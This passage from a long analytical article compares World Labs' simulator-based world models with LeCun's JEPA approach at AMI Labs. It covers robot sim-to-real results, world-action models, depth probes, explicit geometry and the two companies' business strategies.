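2. *Reconstruct.* The system builds a three-dimensional copy that looks right to the robot's cameras.
3. *Add physics.* The copy has to reproduce how objects move, bend and touch. The weight and friction of a real object may be uncertain, so the system uses different modelling techniques for different tasks.
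4. *Check.* The real and simulated robots carry out the same sequence of movements, and the team compares what the cameras see, how the objects move and how the attempt ends.
5. *Vary.* The system changes the lighting, clutter, camera position, physics, starting positions and other conditions to turn one task into thousands of versions.
6. *Train or test.* A policy practises in these versions, or engineers use them to find out where an existing policy fails.
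7. *Return.* The policy runs on the real robot, and its failures guide the next round.

The check in step 4 is hard to pass because the robot cannot use its cameras to correct itself. If the simulated cable bends slightly differently from the real one, the difference can grow until the plug misses the socket. World Labs shows pairs of matching videos for rigid cubes, boxes with moving flaps and elastic cables.

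During training, the simulator also supplies information that is hard to get from a real robot, such as the exact position of every object and the forces between them. Researchers can reset it to the same difficult moment so the robot can try a different action, whereas in the real world someone would have to put everything back by hand.

World Labs reports that the following policies learned entirely in simulation and then worked on real robots:

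| Robot | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ALOHA, with two arms | Packing a box | Worked, including under altered lighting |
| RB-Y1, with two arms | Routing a power cord around a refrigerator | One hour without intervention |
| YAM | Routing, plugging and unplugging a cable | One hour without intervention |
| Flexiv | Moving test tubes into tight spaces | One hour without intervention |
| xArm | Picking single markers out of a pile | One hour without intervention |
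| xArm | Picking single pencils out of a pile | One hour without intervention |

The cable tasks are the most impressive, because a cable can bend in countless ways and stays in contact with the things around it. The range of robots matters too, since a method that worked on only one arm would be much less useful.

But an hour is a short test, and World Labs does not say how many attempts each robot made. If a robot made one attempt a minute and succeeded 60 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5% (at 95% confidence), or 24 failures in an eight-hour shift. The difference between 24 failures and none would decide whether a laboratory bought the robot to move test tubes.

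The claim of "zero real-world training data" means only that the policies did not train on real recordings. The team did use recordings of the real task, including demonstrations, to build the simulation. This approach is worthwhile if one simulation can serve many policies and robots without much extra work for each new task, but World Labs does not report the hours or costs involved.

World Labs also does not make clear how much of the process is automatic. Software can vary the scenes and run the simulated attempts on its own. People chose the tasks and supplied the demonstrations, but the company does not say how much they had to adjust the physics by hand, or who decides which modelling technique suits a task. The system is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check this.

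*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), an academic project, shows the labour that such work can involve. People steered robots to collect demonstrations and then scanned the scene. For each real test, an operator placed the objects to match an image of the simulated starting position laid over live video. People judged whether the real robot had succeeded, while software did so in the simulation.

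### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

A simulation can be useful for testing even if its scores are wrong. Suppose three versions of a policy succeed in 90%, 70% and 50% of simulated attempts, and in 75%, 60% and 35% of real ones. All three simulated scores are too high, but an engineer who used them to choose the best version would choose correctly.

World Labs tested this with a two-armed ALOHA robot that had to pass a cube from one gripper to the other. The company ran each saved version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times in reality. The cube started in positions like those in the policy's training data for half of each set and in new positions for the other half. At a minute per attempt, 2,000 real trials would take 33 hours for every version.

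According to World Labs, policies that did better in simulation also did better on the robot. Simulated scores followed the improvements and plateaus during training, and the policies failed in similar parts of the table in simulation and on the real robot. In one pair of videos, one simulated and one real, the robot grips the cube close to its edge and nearly drops it. The company presents the scores as charts but doesn't state success rates or a correlation in the text.

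The number of real trials limits what the comparison can show. If a policy's true success rate is 80%, a test of 1,000 simulated attempts will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of it. A test of 50 real attempts can easily be off by 11 points, and the measured difference between two such policies can be off by 16. The real tests can therefore confirm that the simulation separates good policies from bad ones, but not that it correctly ranks two policies a few points apart, which engineers often need to do late in development.

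The task is another limitation. The best case for World Labs' simulator comes from policies that handle cables, and good predictions for a rigid, easily measured cube do not guarantee good ones for a power cord.

*PolaRiS* (2025) reports that SIMPLER, the first simulator shown to be useful for evaluating policies that handle objects, did not predict the real performance of recent general-purpose policies well. *PolaRiS* also tested such policies in scenes reconstructed from splats, months before World Labs published its results. World Labs' contribution is to use one system for both training and testing, on several robots and with objects that bend.

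World Labs presents the work as a test of Li's claim that the simulator is the linchpin among world models. Policies trained in a simulator worked on real robots, which shows that a simulator can help to produce a planner. This does not establish that simulation is necessary. It is also little evidence about learned simulators, because World Labs describes its system as a mixture of generated scenes and robot simulation without disclosing which parts it learned from data. Yunzhu Li told Casado that a good simulator does not have to be purely physical or purely data-driven.

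### Li's talk at CoRL

In November, Fei-Fei Li spoke about Atlas at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in Austin, Texas. She said robots have to understand their surroundings, predict the consequences of their actions and cope with a shortage of data, and she matched these problems to renderers, planners and simulators. She also said researchers could debate whether a robot's representation of the world should be implicit or explicit, according to 智东西's *547亿元收购后首次同台！李飞飞对话苏姿丰，详解统一世界模型Atlas* (2026).

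Her best example was Stanford's Main Quad, a large courtyard with arcades and a well-known church. From two photographs, Atlas generated a courtyard with the right sort of arches, but anyone from Stanford would recognise it as wrong. From eight, it reproduced nearly everything except the church, which none of them showed. From 33, including one of the church, it got the whole courtyard essentially right.

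The invented courtyard might do no harm in training, because a delivery robot benefits from practising in many plausible places. But if the simulation is used to test whether the robot can cross the real courtyard, a missing church could make the result worthless.

Li spent little time on robots themselves. *李飞飞最新 CoRL2026 演讲实录* (齐, 2026) records her saying that World Labs was still testing Atlas in simulations for robots that navigate and robots that handle objects. She described robots that trained only in simulation and then worked in the real world without further training, and promised more results soon. She gave no success rates for Atlas in this role. The July results came from SceniX's system, before World Labs introduced Atlas, so they are not evidence about Atlas.

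### Predicting the video and the movements together

Other laboratories are trying to get around the data shortage without building a simulation. They start with a video generator, which has already learned from internet footage how things move, and train it to control a robot. *ZimaBlue* (2026) divides these systems into two families. In one, a model generates a video of the future and a separate process works out the robot's movements. In the other, a single model, which researchers call a *world-action model*, predicts the video and the movements together.

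Ye and colleagues built a prominent example, DreamZero, from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Let *o* be the images so far, *o′* the coming images, *a* the coming movements and *g* the instruction. Leaving out the position of the robot's joints, which the model also receives, DreamZero learns

*p(o′, a | o, g) = p(o′ | o, g) × p(a | o, o′)*

If the instruction is to put a cup in the sink, *p(o′ | o, g)* describes videos in which the cup goes there. The last factor, *p(a | o, o′)*, describes the movements that would produce what such a video shows. The generator learned most of what it needs to make the video from the internet, so it needs robot data mainly to learn what this robot looks like and which movements match the pictures.

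DreamZero generates a short stretch of video and movements, and the robot carries out the movements. The system then replaces the generated images with real ones from the camera before it predicts the next stretch, which keeps errors in the video from building up. The researchers made the process 38 times faster, so it can produce new stretches of movement about seven times a second.

In tests on real robots with new tasks and environments, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress on average as the best VLAs. Progress includes partly finished tasks, so DreamZero did not necessarily complete twice as many. It trained on only about 500 hours of real robot data. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or a different robot at work, without recorded movement data, improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks by over 42%. It adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of unstructured practice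 data.

A result from October is even better evidence that robots can learn by watching. *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026), from researchers at the Korean university KAIST and the company RLWRLD, tested a robot on tasks that appeared in videos of people but not in the robot's training data. Its system, FRED, succeeded in 50.0% of attempts, compared with 10.7% for the best competing world-action model.

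Yunzhu Li is sceptical of training robots inside video models. He told Casado, in the conversation transcribed by 钛媒体, that if a robot pushes an object and the object vanishes, as happens in many generated videos, the robot gets the wrong feedback. This is a strong objection to letting a robot practise inside a video generator, but it matters less for DreamZero, which learns from real recordings and receives new images of the real scene after every stretch of movement. A bad video could still lead DreamZero to make a bad movement, and Ye and colleagues found that generators that made better videos also made better robot policies.

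World-action models are not yet reliable either. On 1 December, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that one from the Chinese company Manifold AI had taken first place on RoboDojo-Sim, a simulated benchmark, with an average success rate of 36.05%. It beat systems from Nvidia, OpenAI and Physical Intelligence. LLMs lead Playground's ranking, however, so there is no agreed winner among the methods.

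### LeCun's reply to synthetic data

LeCun also uses the example of the teenage driver to answer companies that want to make up for missing robot data with simulated data. A system that learned as people do would need far less data, real or simulated. On this view, needing thousands of simulated versions of one packing task suggests that the robot has not learned how boxes behave.

The video-based models partly support LeCun's view. DreamZero learned new tasks from minutes of video because it had already been trained on so much of it. But it learned by generating pixels, which LeCun considers the wrong way to learn about the world. It also predicts a future in which the task goes well and then finds the movements to match, instead of predicting what each possible movement would cause. By LeCun's definition, it is closer to a policy than to a world model.

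Some of these systems are moving towards LeCun's position, though. FRED performs only one step of noise removal, leaving its video unfinished, and passes the generator's internal representation of the future to the part that chooses movements. *One from Infinity* (2026) leaves a pretrained world model unchanged and trains a small network to predict the representation of a future in which the robot has completed its task. Both systems learned about motion from video generation, but neither needs a finished picture to choose the robot's movements.

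LeCun's reply also concerns only training, but simulation can be used for testing too. Even if a robot learned to carry cups in 20 hours, its developers would have to show that it rarely scalds anyone. They would have to test it on wet floors, around crying children and in other conditions that nobody would want to recreate with a real robot carrying hot tea.

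## Where Li and LeCun agree and disagree

Li and LeCun agree about most of what is wrong with today's AI. Both think text alone is not enough. Oreskovic reported that in September, when AMD agreed to buy World Labs, Li wrote on X, "The universe isn't made up of words, it's made of real things." LeCun would agree, though he also expects LLMs to reach a dead end.

Both are also unimpressed by most robot videos. Li complains that they show short tasks in tightly controlled laboratories. LeCun said in Zurich that the spectacular ones often show easy tasks. Engineers can write down the equations for a humanoid robot's own body and use them to make it do acrobatics or kung fu, but it gets "a lot more complicated" once the robot has to interact with its surroundings. Folding a towel, for example, depends on how the towel moves as well as on the robot's own weight and joints.

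Neither Li nor LeCun thinks a video generator understands the world just because its videos look right. Li still counts it as a kind of world model, a renderer, but LeCun does not. *Yann LeCun's Crucial Distinction* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that he posted "world model != {world simulator, video generation}" on X in March, using "!=" to mean "is not equal to". Li accepts that today's systems fall short, and *What Comes After ChatGPT?* (Li, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) discusses physics as what they are missing.

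Finally, both want machines that can act. World Labs' *About Us* lists "anticipating the consequences of actions" among the company's aims, which is close to LeCun's definition of a world model. Li and LeCun disagree about what such a machine should learn to produce.

| | Li | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Images, depth maps and three-dimensional scenes, and eventually actions | A representation of the next state |
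| Training signal | For Atlas, how well the model removes noise from pictures and depth maps | How well the model predicts a representation, plus a term that prevents collapse |
| Unpredictable detail | The model invents a plausible version | The encoder can leave it out |
| Intended user | Designers, film-makers, game developers and people who train robots | The machine's own planner |
| Endpoint | One model that renders, simulates and plans | A machine that plans at several levels of detail and learns new tasks quickly |

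How a model treats unpredictable detail has practical consequences. If Atlas has one photograph of the front of a cottage and a user asks for the view from behind, it has to draw a back wall, with or without a door. A film-maker wants it to invent the missing detail, but a robot that has to leave by the back could plan a route through a door that does not exist. However, a planner whose representation leaves out the back wall cannot prepare for either possibility.

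LeCun's original design addressed this by letting the predictor take an extra input, according to the 2022 account published by Meta. Changing that input produces a set of plausible predictions, for example one with a door and one without. A video generator can also produce several possibilities if it runs repeatedly with different noise. The two approaches therefore differ less here than the table suggests, although the generator has to draw the whole wall each time.

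### LeCun's airflow argument

Li and LeCun disagree most directly about simulation. Li calls the simulator the linchpin among world models. LeCun told his Zurich audience that "world models should not be simulators". He added that they should not be generative models, video generators or digital twins, which are virtual copies of particular machines or buildings. In her June essay for World Labs, Li mentions digital twins as part of the market for simulation and cites Nvidia's estimate that its simulation platform, Omniverse, could serve a market worth more than a trillion dollars.

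LeCun began his argument with the lecture hall, where someone could in principle simulate every particle, including those in the listeners' brains, to find out whether anyone understood him. Nobody could do this in practice, so people use psychology instead. He described the sciences as a series of levels, from particle physics through chemistry and biology to the study of societies. Each level ignores most of the detail below it, which makes longer-range predictions possible.

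His engineering example was an aircraft wing. To design one, engineers divide the air around it into small cells and describe each cell by a few quantities, such as velocity and density. They use the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate how these quantities change. The calculation does not follow the individual air molecules as they bump into one another and into the wing.

This saves an enormous amount of work. A cubic millimetre of air at ground level contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. Describing the position and velocity of each would take six numbers, or 1.5 × 10¹⁷ in all, whereas engineers can describe a cell of that size with about five. The density *ρ* and the velocity *u* of the air in a cell are just totals and averages over its molecules:

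*ρ = (1/V) Σᵢ mᵢ  and  u = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ*

where *V* is the volume of the cell, and *mᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the mass and velocity of molecule *i*.

LeCun also said that a simulation of the molecules would quickly diverge from reality. He is right about individual molecules. A small error in a molecule's direction grows roughly a hundredfold at each collision, so an error of one part in 10¹⁵ would ruin the prediction after about eight collisions, or about a billionth of a second in ordinary air. Averages over many molecules are much more stable, which is why engineers can predict them.

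The right level of detail still depends on the task. Around a spacecraft entering the atmosphere, the air is so thin that the usual averages are no longer accurate, so engineers simulate particles, each representing a great many molecules.

### How much of the dispute is about a word

A fluid simulator is itself an abstraction, so the wing example shows that a good simulator leaves things out. It does not show that a world model should avoid being a simulator, so it does not count against Li's main claim. Li does not ask for a model of every molecule either. An architect's model of a wall, for example, needs only a few flat surfaces and a material.

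The systems that Li, LeCun and the wing designers want all have the same general form. Let *φ(s)* be a simplified description of the state *s*, and *a* an action. The system needs a rule *F* that predicts the next description from the present one:

*φ(s′) ≈ F(φ(s), a)*

For the wing, *φ* is the set of averages and *F* comes from the Navier–Stokes equations. In Li's simulator, *φ* contains shapes, materials and motion, and *F* is the laws of physics or a network that has learned to imitate them. In a JEPA, *φ* is the encoder and *F* is the predictor. All of these are simulators in the ordinary sense.

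Meta's 2022 account of LeCun's ideas called his world model "a kind of simulator" of the part of the world relevant to the task. Ponce, who developed VICReg with LeCun and so is unlikely to have misunderstood the idea, still uses the word. He describes the learned part of such a system as "the representation, the simulator" in *Are World Models set to transform AI?*

The airflow argument weakens one of Li's supporting points. In the June essay she calls language an abstraction of the world, but she calls geometry, physics and dynamics "the world itself". Geometry is an abstraction too. A mesh of flat triangles, for example, leaves out the fine roughness that helps determine whether a cup slides. Geometry may be the best description for many purposes, but Li cannot show this just by calling it more real than the alternatives.

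LeCun's position differs from Li's in substance as well as wording, because he wants the machine to learn what to leave out. He pointed out in Zurich that nobody can reduce a turbojet, a chemical plant or a patient to a small number of equations. He wants to learn a "phenomenological model", which captures how the whole system behaves without working it out from the parts. A perfect three-dimensional copy of a patient's body would not tell a doctor how the patient will respond to a new drug. Li includes drug discovery among the fields that depend on "something simulation-shaped", but her emphasis on geometry is much more useful for modeling a kitchen than for modeling blood chemistry.

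### Whether geometry has to be explicit

The rest of the dispute is empirical. A robot needs information about where things are, but it is unclear whether it needs explicit surfaces with coordinates or whether the spatial information in a learned representation is enough.

World Labs has used both approaches. Rubloff notes in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* that RTFM had no explicit geometry. Atlas can output explicit geometry, but like a JEPA, it is a large neural network between input and output. World Labs said in its September announcement that 2D images and videos are enough for some applications, but that robotics, games, design and visual effects often require explicit 3D output. The company therefore cares more about the model's output than about how the model stores the scene internally.

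LeCun's best evidence that a model can learn about depth implicitly comes from V-JEPA 2.1, the video model released in March 2026. In Zurich he introduced it by talking about babies, who he said learn that the world is three-dimensional because depth is the best explanation of how their view changes when their head moves. If a camera moves sideways by a distance *t*, a point at depth *d* shifts across the image by

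*shift = ft / d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a movement of 6 centimetres, a cup 1 metre away shifts by 60 pixels and a wall 4 metres away by 15, so predicting video rewards a sense of depth.

According to TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), the developers trained the model on visible patches as well as hidden ones and measured prediction error at several layers inside the encoder instead of only at the end. Both changes help the encoder keep track of where things are.

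To test for depth, researchers leave the finished encoder unchanged and train a *linear probe*, which estimates depth from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. If *hᵢ* is the representation of patch *i*, the estimate is

*d̂ᵢ = w·hᵢ + c*

and training on images with known depths sets the weights *w* and the constant *c*. The usual measure of error is the root mean square:

*RMSE = √( (1/N) Σᵢ (d̂ᵢ − dᵢ)² )*

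According to JEPA Wiki's *Benchmarks and Results*, V-JEPA 2.1's depth estimates had an error of 0.307 metres on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes, and 2.461 metres on KITTI's street scenes. The wiki lists the indoor result as the best so far. LeCun said that V-JEPA 2.1 predicted depth from a single image better than the image network DINOv2, but he gave no figures for the comparison.

In the wiki's other results, V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 are almost equally good at naming what is in a photograph, with 85.1% and 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The changes to the training mattered much more for marking the outlines of objects, where the score rose from 24.4 to 47.9 out of 100 on ADE20K and from 45.9 to 73.5 on the street scenes of Cityscapes. The newer network was also bigger, which may explain part of the gain. Still, a JEPA can be very good at recognising objects while representing their locations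 only roughly.

### What the depth result proves

The depth result shows that the encoder carries information about distance even though its main training included no depth measurements. That information is easy to extract, since a weighted sum can recover it while doing little calculation of its own. LeCun drew a fairly modest conclusion, saying that the system understands that the world is three-dimensional, but "understands with double quotes".

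The result is too inaccurate for many physical tasks. An error of 31 centimetres is small enough for distinguishing a cup from the wall behind it, but far too large for guiding a robot's fingers. The average also may not show where the errors are. A model that was 31 centimetres off everywhere would get the same score as one that was exact on 99% of the pixels and 3 metres off on the rest. The second model would be much more useful to a robot, as long as the inaccurate pixels were not on the cup.

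The probe also learns the scale from its labels. Doubling both *t* and *d* leaves the shift unchanged, so a small camera moving through an exact miniature of a house could record the same video as a normal camera moving through the real one. Familiar objects can give a network information about size, but nothing makes it represent that size in metres. *DepState-JEPA* (2026), which used V-JEPA 2.1's testing procedure on several depth models, makes clear that one model's encoder was trained without true depths, while its probe was trained with them.

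More importantly for LeCun's purposes, a depth probe tests the encoder, not the predictor. It estimates depth in a scene the encoder has already processed, whereas a planner needs a prediction of where the cup will be after the robot pushes it. A better test would apply the probe to the predicted representation and compare its depth estimate with the depth a camera measured after the push. Even a perfect depth map covers only the surfaces visible to the camera, so it leaves out the back of the cup.

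A robot experiment provides stronger evidence. A real robot's success rate at grasping was 20 percentage points higher with V-JEPA 2.1 than with V-JEPA 2-AC. This supports LeCun's view that a robot can use spatial information without turning it into an explicit scene. It also fits Li's view that geometry matters for action, since the newer encoder kept more spatial detail.

The approaches can be combined. *JEPADepth* (Grigore and Popa, 2026) adds a JEPA training objective to a conventional system that estimates depth explicitly. The conventional part learns by using its depth estimates to reconstruct one video frame from another, and the JEPA part learns by predicting the representations of hidden regions. A collaboration between AMD and the University of Bologna aims to add explicit geometry and depth to VLAs and world models, a layer its announcement says they "still lack". AMD now owns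 World Labs and hopes to sell chips for this kind of work, so it has a financial interest in that claim.

### Jobs that need exact geometry

It is hard to design without explicit geometry. An architect who needs an 85-centimetre doorway cannot use an estimate that may be 31 centimetres off. A more accurate probe would help, but the architect also has to widen the doorway, check that the wall still stands up and send the drawing to a builder. These tasks require a file that other people and their software can read.

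It is also useful for checking collisions. If *A* is the surface of a robot arm and *B* is the surface of everything around it, software can calculate the clearance:

*clearance = min ‖x − y‖, over all points x in A and y in B*

An engineer can then reject any movement that brings the clearance below, say, 2 centimetres, and can see which two points came too close. LeCun's planner would need a small trained network to judge the danger from a representation, with the problems described earlier for guardrails. But the explicit calculation is only as accurate as the surfaces it uses. If somebody has moved a chair since the last scan, the software will give a precise clearance for the old layout. A robot could use a learned representation to choose a movement and explicit depth measurements to check it.

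Shared virtual spaces may be the clearest case for Li's approach. If two people in headsets carry a virtual table together, the table has to be in the same place for both. With a stored scene, the computer can send each headset the table's new position as a few numbers, and each headset can draw its own view. World Labs' *Research & Insights* describes three-dimensional scenes as a medium that lets people and AI systems "generate, edit, simulate, and share worlds together". A JEPA has no pictures or surfaces to share, and LeCun does not propose using it for this.

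Explicit geometry is therefore most valuable when people or other programs have to use the result. The case for it is weaker when a single robot only has to choose its next movement. To settle the question for robots, researchers would have to give the same robot the same training data and tasks, once with an explicit scene and once with a learned representation. World Labs' July results and Meta's tests of V-JEPA 2-AC came from different tasks, data and training methods, so comparing their success rates would not show which representation was better.

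### Customers and partners

The companies have chosen markets that suit their technology. World Labs mainly serves people who make virtual places, and has added robot training. In November, it was offering tools that reconstruct scenes from photographs, turn splats into meshes and change the lighting. Autodesk, an investor and adviser, sells software to many of the architects and film-makers who might use these tools. AMD gives World Labs chips and engineers, and Li presents hardware as part of the scientific problem. She wrote in September that without a focused effort on hardware, AI "remains trapped in the digital world".

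AMI Labs is aiming at machines and processes that are hard to describe with equations. LeCun said in Zurich that robotics was only one use, along with industrial control and anything else that produces continuous, noisy data. Pascale Fung, a co-founder and the company's chief research and innovation officer, gave an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML on 7 July. According to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, she spoke about assistants in smart glasses as well as robots, drones and cars. Such an assistant might see that the wearer is at an unfamiliar ticket machine in the Paris metro and explain which buttons to press.

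AMI Labs' best-known partner is Nabla, which makes AI software for doctors. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alex LeBrun, co-founded Nabla. Lao Dong's *AMI Labs first reveals AI technology under development* reported that the agreement under which he moved gives Nabla access to AMI Labs' models. LeCun said that Meta could become the first customer. LeCun and LeBrun argue that LLMs are risky in medicine because they make things up. The concern is reasonable, but much of the paperwork that doctors want help with consists of language, where a JEPA has no obvious advantage.

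World Labs is well ahead commercially, since people can already pay for its models. AMI Labs may be harder to judge for some time. The forecasting company FutureSearch gave a median estimate of $4.5 billion for AMI's value at the end of 2027, with an 80% chance that it will be between $4.4 billion and $18.5 billion. Investors valued AMI at $3.5 billion before adding $1.03 billion in March, so the median forecast implies almost no increase, though the range allows a small chance of a large one.

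### Publication and secrecy

AMI Labs promises to be the more open of the two companies. It plans to publish its research while licensing its technology to industrial partners, and the trade site VKTR says the company has also promised to release substantial parts of its code. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* describes AMI Labs as an alternative to increasingly closed AI laboratories.

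It has kept some of that promise. FutureSearch noted that the theoretical papers on JEPA in spring 2026 came without demonstrations or model weights, the numbers needed to run a trained model. By October, French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) had reported three connected papers on robot models and planning, along with activity on GitHub, where developers share code. LeCun had already told the Zurich audience that the code for a small planning model was available. Fung also mentioned an open dataset, Action 100M.

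Neither World Labs nor AMI Labs has said much about its commercial plans. At the All In conference in September, Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice president for world models, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing products publicly. ClawBeat reported this in *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article. Even Physicl, which supplies data to world-model companies, knew little about how they would use it. ClawBeat suggests that the companies are trying not to attract competitors, and describes World Labs' many demonstrations as displays of what its technology can do rather than a focused product.

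The criticism of World Labs soon applied less. The company agreed to join AMD eight days after the article came out, and released Atlas to the public in November. But anyone can use Atlas without learning much about how it works, while it is easier to study AMI Labs' methods than to buy anything from the company.

### What they say about each other

Li and LeCun have mostly argued about definitions, without addressing each other. LeCun did not name Li or World Labs when he rejected simulators in Zurich, and his sharpest remarks there were about people who work on video generation and "call this world models". Li's June essay does not mention LeCun or JEPA. She lists "model-based systems" among the attempts to build planners, and would probably include a robot that uses his method in that category.

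Fung compared the approaches more directly at ICML, where she contrasted JEPA with generative world models such as Nvidia's Cosmos and Google's Genie. She said JEPA models are smaller, faster and less sensitive to noise. On IntPhys 2, a test of whether a model can recognise impossible events, she reported that generative models scored at most 55.6%, and that JEPA models did better but still fell short of people. Some of her other comparisons used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so they are poor evidence about the best models of late 2026.

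Ponce has worked with LeCun but is more cautious. He finds it plausible that predicting representations is more efficient, but says this "has not yet been clearly demonstrated". V-JEPA 2-AC was much faster than Cosmos on one robot task. That is good evidence for that task, but Cosmos was not built for it, and one comparison cannot show that the advantage holds generally.

According to the article that quotes Ponce, other prominent researchers want world models for different reasons. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks they could supply the physical understanding and reasoning that LLMs lack. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants a safer AI system whose world model generates theories to explain the data.
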